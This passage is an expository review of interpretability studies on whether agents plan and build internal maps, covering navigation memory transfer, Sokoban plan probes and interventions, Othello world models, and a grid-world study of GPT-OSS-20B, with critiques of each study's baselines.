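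3. The second agent makes the same trip. The researchers have trained it by reward to do this in other buildings, without changing the first agent.

The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent. With a blank memory, or one produced by an untrained network on the first agent's route, its path efficiency was 13 points lower and its success rate 4 points lower. These controls are a fairer comparison than the first agent's 62.9 per cent, because the second agent attempted only the trips that the first had completed. Leaving out the first agent's failures would alone raise its average to about 66 per cent (62.9/0.951). The inherited memory helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the goal back to the start.

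This is stronger evidence than the decoded floor plan because it shows that the stored information is good enough to navigate by. A plan that scores 32.5 per cent might be too inaccurate for choosing a route. The decoder was also trained on correct floor plans, whereas the second agent learned to use the memory from rewards alone. But because the second agent had to learn to use it, the experiment does not show that the first agent uses the same information in the same way.

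### What the memory leaves out

Another decoder predicted where the agent had been earlier in its trip. Its errors were larger for detours, such as going down a dead end and coming back. In a sample of 216 trips, 62 per cent included at least one detour, and the detours averaged 101 steps. The second agent mostly skipped the detours.

This suggests that the memory might hold the route with its detours removed, which would be a simpler explanation for the shortcuts. Such a record would work in both directions without a map of the surrounding space. Wijmans and colleagues argue against this because the second agent also crossed ground that the first had never visited. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second was on average 0.32 metres from the first one's path, or 0.55 metres on the way back. These distances are small, and an agent with a blank memory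 would also stray from the earlier path. There is therefore good evidence for useful spatial memory, but weaker evidence that it works like a map.

The results may not apply to agents that can see. For an agent with a depth camera, the floor plan from the trained memory scored slightly worse on overlap than the one from an untrained memory (40.1 against 42.9 per cent). It scored better on a measure that gives open and blocked areas equal weight (61.8 against 53.1 per cent). The team could not run the memory transfer on such agents because their routes were already close to the shortest possible. An agent with a camera may have less need to store the layout, since it can look again.

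### Sokoban and the benefit of waiting

In Sokoban, a player on a small grid pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. Sokoban is a popular test of planning because one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the network that later researchers studied. The network is *model-free*, meaning it has no separate component for predicting what its actions will do. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates the whole memory three times before every move, and researchers call each update a *tick*.

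The first sign of planning was that the network played better when it had to wait. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six steps of waiting at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The network also delayed on its own by walking in circles before making a push it could not undo.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels that make the reason for this clearer. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target side by side at its entrance, and another box and target at its far end. Pushing the first box onto the target beside it blocks the corridor, even though it looks like a good first move. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten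 and three when it was fourteen. We would expect this if information about the far end had to spread back along the corridor one stretch at a time. A learned rule of thumb that takes several ticks to compute might produce a similar pattern, though, so behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right.

### Reading future moves from single squares

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square:

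- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if it ever does

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. For every layer, the team trained linear probes on only the 32 numbers belonging to a single square. These probes predicted both facts far better than probes trained on the board itself. Adding the eight surrounding squares helped little, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

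Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar probes on their own copy of the network, using harder levels, and scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real moves and gives few false alarms. Plain accuracy would be misleading because "never" is the right answer for most squares. F1 was 86 per cent for box pushes and 72 per cent for the player's own moves. The box probe was over 90 per cent accurate up to 50 moves ahead.

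Reading the probes after every tick shows how the plan develops. In Bush and colleagues' examples, chains of arrows, often several at once, grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Some early plans send a box through a corridor where the player could not get behind it to push, and a longer route replaces them a few ticks later. When the team made the network wait for five steps (15 ticks) before each of 1,000 games, the decoded plan came steadily closer to the moves the network eventually made.

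### Changing the plan

The plan might still be a by-product that has no influence on the moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes or five sets of random vectors.

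| Layer changed | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and for the player's route their success rate had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Some must have diverted the player much of the time, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route makes the agent less likely to take it. The clearest result is for the box's route in layer 3, where random changes almost never worked. After a successful intervention, the probes also decoded a new plan along the long route, including at squares the team had not changed.

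These levels were easy and each had an alternative route ready. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the plan at just one square, and found that adding a fixed vector was not enough. If a probe's vector for "right" is w, adding it to the activity h raises the probe's score for "right" from w·h to w·h + ‖w‖². Suppose the score is −10 and ‖w‖² is 4. The new score is −6, and "right" may still lose to another direction. They therefore used the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level α:

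h′ = h + w × max(0, α − w·h) / ‖w‖²

Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions to zero. This changed a box's movement to the requested direction 49 per cent of the time. The success rate was 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. For the player's own moves, the figures were only 7 and 21 per cent, although the player's route had been easier to change than the box's in Bush and colleagues' hand-built levels. Bush and colleagues had altered several squares and repeated most of the changes at every step, which probably explains much of the difference. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening, the network usually went back to a better plan.

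### Finding the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that much of the plan can be read without a probe. The network's memory has 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. They inspected every channel and identified 59 *path channels* that hold parts of the plan. For example, one is active on the squares from which the player will push a box to the right. Some channels cover about the next ten moves and others those 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

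They tested these labels by erasing what a channel had carried over from the previous step while letting it recompute its activity from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent. The network therefore depends heavily on the stored plan to solve these levels.

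They then changed the channels to make the network take a different action:

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Player probe from the 2024 study | 20.7% |
| Channels that hold only the next action | 98.9–99.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also used channels that merely correlate with the plan. The table supports this for the player's moves. For the boxes, however, the difference is less than four points and the margins of error overlap, so the probe controlled the network nearly as well. The near-perfect result for the next-action channels is less informative about planning, because those channels feed almost directly into the output.

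### How the plan grows, and how dead ends disappear

The path channels also let the team trace how the network's weights build a plan:

1. Weights that read the board activate a few squares next to each box and target.
2. Other weights extend this activity by one square at a time in the same direction. Weaker connections start a turn, so plans tend to go straight until something blocks them.
3. Walls add negative activity, which stops the plan. The negative activity then spreads back along the blocked route and weakens it, so that another route can take over.
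4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

To test the third step, they turned the negative activity positive at points where a plan was about to collapse. The neighbouring part of the plan then survived in 85 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 49 per cent in the short-term ones. In one level, the altered network kept a plan that went through a wall. To test the fourth step, they used a level with two equally good routes and cut the connections between the two competing directions. Both routes stayed active.

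Four more networks, trained separately, had similar channels and connections. The account is incomplete because it does not explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to the board sometimes changes the plan.

Whether this counts as search depends on how the network compares alternatives. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, because they could not find any such value in its memory. In 2025 they showed that routes do compete, and that the network has a fairly crude way of choosing between them. They gave it two half-finished plans, for routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route because the activity along that route was stronger when it reached the target.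 The network normally prefers short routes only because they join up sooner.

Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them. The interventions are good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans came mainly from hand-picked examples until the 2025 tests of dead ends. Those tests show that the network rejects impossible routes, but not that it weighs the merits of possible ones.

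### Boards unlike those in training

Bush and colleagues also changed the levels in ways that never occurred in training. The network still formed plans when there were five or six boxes, and even when there was no player on the board, although it sometimes lost those plans later. When the team added a wall across a planned route during play, the network replaced the route with a new one. Removing a wall to open a shorter route had less consistent effects, and in two of the five examples the plan did not change. The team suggests the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often each response occurs.

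The network has a clearer limit on larger boards. It trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. Taufeeque and colleagues built a zigzag level that it could solve at sizes up to 15 by 15 but no larger. In another level, which it solved at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30, the plan in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares.

A simplified calculation shows why this happens. If each extension keeps 80 per cent of the activity, 11 per cent is left after 10 squares and about 0.1 per cent after 30. If the weights are 1.2 times as strong, each extension keeps 96 per cent, and 29 per cent is left after 30 squares. If they are 1.4 times as strong, each extension raises the activity to 112 per cent of its previous level, so it grows with distance and bad routes no longer die out.

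The real network behaved similarly. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve the zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25 and the other level up to 40 by 40. The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40 by 40 board, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. Either way, the internal evidence led to a repair that the failures alone would not have suggested. It also suggests that the limit on the network's competence here is the distance over which it can sustain a plan.

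### Which network uses the information?

The experiments on the two agents differ in which network acts on the information and whether that network first had to learn to do so.

| Experiment | What acts on the information | Extra training to read it? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor plan decoded from memory | Nothing | Yes, on correct floor plans | The memory contains information about the layout |
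| Memory given to a second agent | The second agent | Yes, by reward | The memory is useful for navigation |
| Sokoban plan changed | The original network | No | The network acts on its plan |
| Path channels erased | The original network | No | Good play depends on the stored plan |

An experiment on the navigator comparable to the Sokoban interventions would remove a wall from its memory and check whether the same agent then tries to walk through that wall. Wijmans and colleagues did not do this. A similar experiment is missing for a language-model agent when researchers have decoded its map but not used the map to control the agent.

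The Sokoban network is also unusually easy to study, because its memory has the same layout as the board, and boxes and targets are obvious places to start a plan. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network without this kind of memory and, in preliminary tests, in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Other researchers have begun to use the approach and its findings. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends probing to driving agents, looking for the car's own plan and for predictions about the vehicles around it. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist of claims about planning in reinforcement-learning agents that closely matches Bush and colleagues' findings, such as that moves can be decoded several steps ahead and that plans grow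 from both boxes and targets.

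## A language-model agent in a grid world: actions compared with decoded beliefs

An agent that steps away from its goal may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it with wrong information about where things are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these explanations for a language model. They used the model's activations to decode a map of the surroundings, which they call the agent's *belief*, and checked whether moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map.

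The model was GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published. It writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Moves on a text grid

The model receives the whole grid as text, with one symbol for each cell. This invented example uses the same format, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall:

```
  0 1 2 3 4 5 6
0 # # # # # # #
1 # _ _ _ _ _ #
2 # _ _ _ _ _ #
3 # _ A _ _ G #
4 # _ _ _ _ _ #
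5 # _ _ _ _ _ #
6 # # # # # # #
```

The model is prompted to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model outputs "up", "down", "left" or "right", a program moves the agent, and the model receives the new grid. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

Arghal and colleagues first tried hiding the cells the agent had not yet seen. In that setup, GPT-OSS-20B doubled back needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made the same mistakes except for running into walls. Showing the agent the full grid keeps memory and exploration from complicating the results.

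The team judged each move using A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A move is optimal if it begins a shortest path to the goal. In the example, only "right" is optimal. If the goal were one row higher, "up" and "right" would both be optimal. The agent's accuracy is the share of its moves that are optimal.

The test used five grid sizes and six wall densities, from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze without loops). For each combination, the agent attempted ten grids, ten times each. An attempt ended when the agent had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest path required.

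The agent's accuracy fell from 97.3 per cent on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7 per cent on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100 per cent in open rooms to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Part of the drop in mazes comes from the scoring, because fewer moves count as correct there. Random moves would be right almost half the time in an open room, where two of the four moves are usually optimal, but only a quarter of the time in a maze without loops, where just one is. The agent still did far better than chance in mazes.

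The decline was gradual, so the agent's competence has no sharp boundary. Grid size and wall density could serve as the demands in an ability profile like those for Animal-AI agents. Distance to the goal mattered less. With size and wall density held constant, it made a clear difference only on the larger grids. The team used the model's "low" reasoning setting for all of these results because, at a higher setting, the model did not finish reasoning about large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens.

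### Rotated grids and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which makes the task harder. Across 300 matched pairs, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to accuracy or success, and the measured effects were small. They concluded that the agent responds to the structure of the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

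However, the test could miss a bias toward one direction. If an agent does well when the goal is to the right and badly when it is to the left, reflection would make the easy grids hard and the hard grids easy. The average would not change if the original set contained equal numbers of both. Comparing the size of the difference between each grid and its reflection with the difference between repeated attempts at the same grid would reveal such a bias.

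Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. When the team removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of attempts when the key was present and in 75.5 per cent when it was absent. With about 100 attempts of each kind, chance could easily produce a gap of four points.

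The team suggests that the model associates keys with goals because collecting keys is common in games. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which described at length how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door. The 75 per cent figure should also be compared with chance, since on open floor roughly half of random moves bring the agent closer to any given object. The key probably did attract the agent, but these results don't show how strongly, or whether the attraction came from training or from the prompt.

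### From an Othello board to a map query

The method for decoding the map comes from work on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap opposing discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The model never received the board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

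Li and colleagues asked whether the model's activations contained the state of the board. They trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify that square as black, white or empty. At the seventh of the model's eight layers, nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong 22.2 per cent of the time, only a little better than the 28.7 per cent for an untrained network. The team concluded that the model did not represent the board in a simple linear form.

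That conclusion depended on the labels. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes could then read the board accurately. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black moves next, or if neither is true. A linear probe can read ownership directly, but it cannot compute colour from ownership and whose turn it is, just as it could not compute whether two activations had the same sign in the earlier example.

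There is also good evidence that the Othello model uses its internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded one disc as the other colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. They had to repeat the change at successive layers, because later layers could otherwise recover the original board from unchanged activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that changing activations along the linear probes' directions also changed the model's behaviour. These interventions help to address the concern in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) that a probe can pick up spurious correlations.

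Arghal and colleagues used one probe for every cell. Its input is

[h, x, y]

where h is a list of activations and x and y are the coordinates of a cell. The output is "agent", "goal", "wall", "open" or "padding", where padding fills out the smaller grids to 15 by 15. To draw a map, the researchers keep h fixed and query the probe about each cell in turn. For the example grid, a perfect probe would answer "goal" for row 3, column 5.

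They took activations from three formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to reason, and from the corresponding tokens after it finishes. They trained a linear probe and a nonlinear one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units.

### What the linear probe could not draw

The nonlinear probe classified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. Arghal and colleagues report 39.1 per cent for the linear probe on 11-by-11 grids, but the chart on their conference poster shows 31.6 per cent for that size and 39.1 per cent for 15-by-15 grids. They concluded that the model encodes its environment nonlinearly.

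With this design, though, a linear probe would do badly however the model encoded the grid. For each type of cell, it computes a score

w·h + ux + vy + b

where w, u, v and b are fixed after training. The activations add the same amount, w·h, to the score of every cell in the grid. Along any row, the "wall" score minus the "open" score is therefore a straight line. It cannot be positive at the left edge, negative in the middle and positive again at the right edge, so the probe cannot draw even an empty room with walls on both sides.

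The nonlinear probe does not have this limitation because it can combine the activations with the coordinates. It would be fairer to train a separate linear probe for each cell, as Li and colleagues did for Othello. If those probes also failed, there would be much better evidence that the encoding is nonlinear.

### How much of the map is there?

The table gives the nonlinear probe's results before reasoning. To locate the agent and the goal, the team took the cell with the highest probability for each.

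| Grid | Cells classified correctly | Agent in the right cell | Goal in the right cell | Average error in goal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 72.4% | 83% | 80% | 0.78 steps |
| 9 × 9 | 69.4% | 45% | 52% | 1.14 steps |
| 11 × 11 | 74.7% | 42% | 37% | 1.45 steps |
| 13 × 13 | 70.7% | 27% | 40% | 1.81 steps |
| 15 × 15 | 69.0% | 40% | 20% | 2.33 steps |

On 11-by-11 grids, the probe classified about 75 per cent of cells correctly, but a fixed guess that ignores the activations might do better. The probe recognised 68 per cent of walls and 81 per cent of open cells, which, combined with the overall accuracy, implies that roughly 58 of the 121 cells were walls. If a border surrounds each grid, as in the prompt's example, it accounts for 40 of those walls. Guessing an empty room with a border every time would then get about 83 per cent of cells right, missing only the other 18 walls,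 the agent and the goal.

The positions of the agent and the goal are much better evidence of a map. On an 11-by-11 grid, the probe found the goal 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for a random guess among the 81 inner cells. When the probe was wrong, it was usually close. But the decoded positions are imprecise, because the probe typically labelled about four cells as the agent and five or six as the goal.

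Decoding worked best in the middle of the network. Overall accuracy on 11-by-11 grids was 71 per cent at layer 7, 75 per cent at layer 15 and 70 per cent at layer 23.

After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to read:

| Share recognised | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | 68% | 68% |
| Open cells | 81% | 51% |
| Agent | 85% | 55% |
| Goal | 83% | 56% |
| All cells | 75% | 60% |

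Arghal and colleagues suggest that the activations shift from representing the surroundings to selecting the next action. This is plausible because the position of the goal matters less once the agent has chosen a move in its reasoning.

The model may still have the information despite the fall in accuracy. The text of the grid stays in the prompt, and a transformer can use the activations at those tokens whenever it produces a new word, so it does not need to keep a copy at the formatting tokens. A blurred map decoded from those formatting tokens may therefore poorly reflect the information available to the model when it chooses a move, which weakens the case for calling that map the agent's belief.

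### Wrong on the true grid, right on the decoded one

For the central test, Arghal and colleagues ran the path-finding algorithm on the decoded map. On average across the five grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded one. They concluded that a substantial share of the agent's failures comes from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

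The average combines very different shares, such as 88.4 per cent at a wall density of 0.2 and only 37.4 per cent in mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes. The average also gives equal weight to 7-by-7 grids, where under 3 per cent of moves were wrong, and 15-by-15 grids, where 21 per cent were.

The example grid shows how the test works. The agent is at row 3, column 2, and the goal is at row 3, column 5. Suppose the agent moves up, which is wrong. The result of the test depends on where the probe places the goal:

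| Decoded goal | Optimal moves on the decoded map | Does "up" count as right? |
|---|---|---|
| Row 3, column 5 (correct) | Right | No |
| Row 2, column 5 (one cell too high) | Up, right | Yes |
| Row 4, column 5 (one cell too low) | Down, right | No |
| Row 3, column 4 (one cell too far left) | Right | No |

If the model had placed the goal one row too high and acted on that, the second row would correctly explain the mistake. But the probe's error might also be unrelated to the move. If the decoded goal were equally likely to be one cell too high, too low or too far left, "up" would count as right a third of the time. If the decoded goal were equally likely to be in any of the 24 other open cells, "up" would count as right whenever it was in row 1 or 2, which contain 10 of the 24 cells, or 42 per cent.

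So a map with a randomly misplaced goal can appear to explain many mistakes. The rate differs between grids, so 42 per cent is not the baseline for the whole experiment. Arghal and colleagues give no overall baseline, which makes 57.9 per cent hard to interpret. They could calculate one by shifting each decoded position by the same distance in a random direction. If the real maps explained clearly more mistakes than the shifted ones, the probe's errors would be related to the agent's.

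Even a random map would probably explain fewer mistakes in mazes than in open rooms, because fewer moves in a maze are optimal for any given goal. The decline from 88.4 to 37.4 per cent therefore doesn't show that the model's representation matters less in mazes.

Walls missing from the decoded map cause a related problem. If there were a wall directly to the right of the agent in the example, moving right would be wrong, but it would look optimal if the probe missed the wall. An agent that always headed straight for the goal would make this mistake even if it represented every wall correctly. On 11-by-11 grids, the reported figures imply that the decoded maps contained about a fifth fewer walls than the true ones, so they would make many mistakes of this kind look optimal.

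### Which map predicts the moves better?

If the decoded map guided the agent's moves, it should predict them better than the true grid does, at least where the two imply different moves. The next table compares them. Its last two columns are estimated from the published averages.

| Grid | Right on the true grid | Right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that the decoded map makes right | Right only on the decoded map | Right only on the true grid |
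|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% | 1.3% | 8.5% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 11.8% | 18.6% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% | 13.3% | 14.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% | 12.8% | 13.0% |

On 11-by-11 grids, 84.1 per cent of the agent's moves were right on the true grid and 77.3 per cent were right on the decoded map. Of the 15.9 per cent that were wrong on the true grid, 74.2 per cent were right on the decoded map, which is 11.8 per cent of all moves. So 77.3 − 11.8 = 65.5 per cent of moves were right on both, and 84.1 − 65.5 = 18.6 per cent were right only on the true grid.

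Some moves fit only the true grid, and others fit only the decoded map. At every grid size, the first group is at least as large as the second, and on the smaller grids it is much larger. The decoded map did slightly better at one wall density, 0.4, with 90.0 per cent against 88.9 per cent for the true grid. These results give little reason to think that the decoded map is closer than the true grid to whatever the model acts on.

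Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to reducing the blurred decoded positions to one cell for the agent and one for the goal. Their explanation is reasonable, because the probe may be less accurate than the representation it reads. To allow for the blur, they also scored moves against the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions. On this measure, the decoded maps explained more of the agent's moves than the true grid did.

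But allowing more positions can raise the score and never lower it, because each extra position can make another move count as right but can't make a right move count as wrong. In the example, allowing the goal to be in row 2, 3 or 4 of column 5 makes "up", "right" and "down" acceptable, so only "left" would be a mistake. If each position independently had a 42 per cent chance of making a given move right, at least one of three positions would make it right 80 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten would over 99 per cent of the time. Real candidates lie close together, so the score would rise more slowly, but it would rise even if the map had no influence on the agent.

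A better measure would use the probe's probabilities to predict a single move and check whether the agent made it. This would account for the blur in the decoded map without giving a high score to a map that makes almost every move acceptable.

### Decoding the next ten moves

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a plan by training a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same formatting tokens. They measured how often the transformer's first N predictions were all correct. Random guessing among four moves would get all N right with probability 0.25ᴺ.

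Their best decoder, which had two layers, predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5 per cent from activations after it. For sequences of five or more moves, it predicted better from the activations before reasoning. The team interprets this as a shift from a longer plan to the immediate action, which fits the decline in the decoded map.

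The number of moves at which the order reverses depends on the decoder. When the decoder had four layers instead of two, the activations from before reasoning already gave better results at four moves, with 13 per cent of sequences correct compared with 9 per cent after reasoning.

These scores are far above random guessing, which would get four moves right only 0.4 per cent of the time. But paths often continue in a straight line, so random guessing is too easy a baseline. Suppose the agent repeats its previous move 70 per cent of the time (an invented figure). A decoder that could read only the next move, with 41.5 per cent accuracy, and repeated it four times would be right

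0.415 × 0.7³ = 14 per cent

of the time. The team had its decoder predict all ten moves at once, so that it could not build a plan by continuing from its own earlier predictions. This does not prevent the decoder from giving the same answer for every move. A comparison with straight-line continuation would show how much more the activations contain.

Another reason for caution is that the agent receives a new prompt with the current grid before each move and reasons afresh, so a later move need not follow an earlier plan. Activations that contain only the rough direction of the goal would still help predict several moves, because the agent usually heads that way.

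### Changing the activations

To find out whether the model uses the decoded information, Arghal and colleagues ran preliminary *activation patching* experiments. They gave the model a second version of a grid, with the agent or the goal in a different place, and copied activations from that run into the run on the original grid.

Patching a single layer at the formatting tokens had no effect. The model's choice changed only when the team replaced the activations in all layers at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the answer.

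The successful patches provide little evidence about the decoded map. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. The model computes its answer directly from the last layer at the final token, so replacing all the activations there should carry over the other run's answer. These patches confirm that the procedure works, but they do not show how the model chooses a move.

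The failed patches are evidence against a simple account in which the map at one layer of the formatting tokens determines the model's move, though the map may still have some influence. After a change at one layer, later layers can take information from the unaltered grid tokens again, which is why Li and colleagues changed several successive layers in the Othello model. Arghal and colleagues also cite recent work by Choi and colleagues, who found that probes can often read information from a single layer even when changing the output requires edits in many places.

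Researchers changed the plans decoded from Sokoban agents, and the agents followed the new plans. The comparable experiment here would move the decoded goal at the formatting tokens, across several layers, without changing the grid text. If the agent then headed for the new position, that would show that the map helps guide it. Without that result, the map may be a by-product that can be decoded but isn't used, while the model chooses its moves from the grid text.
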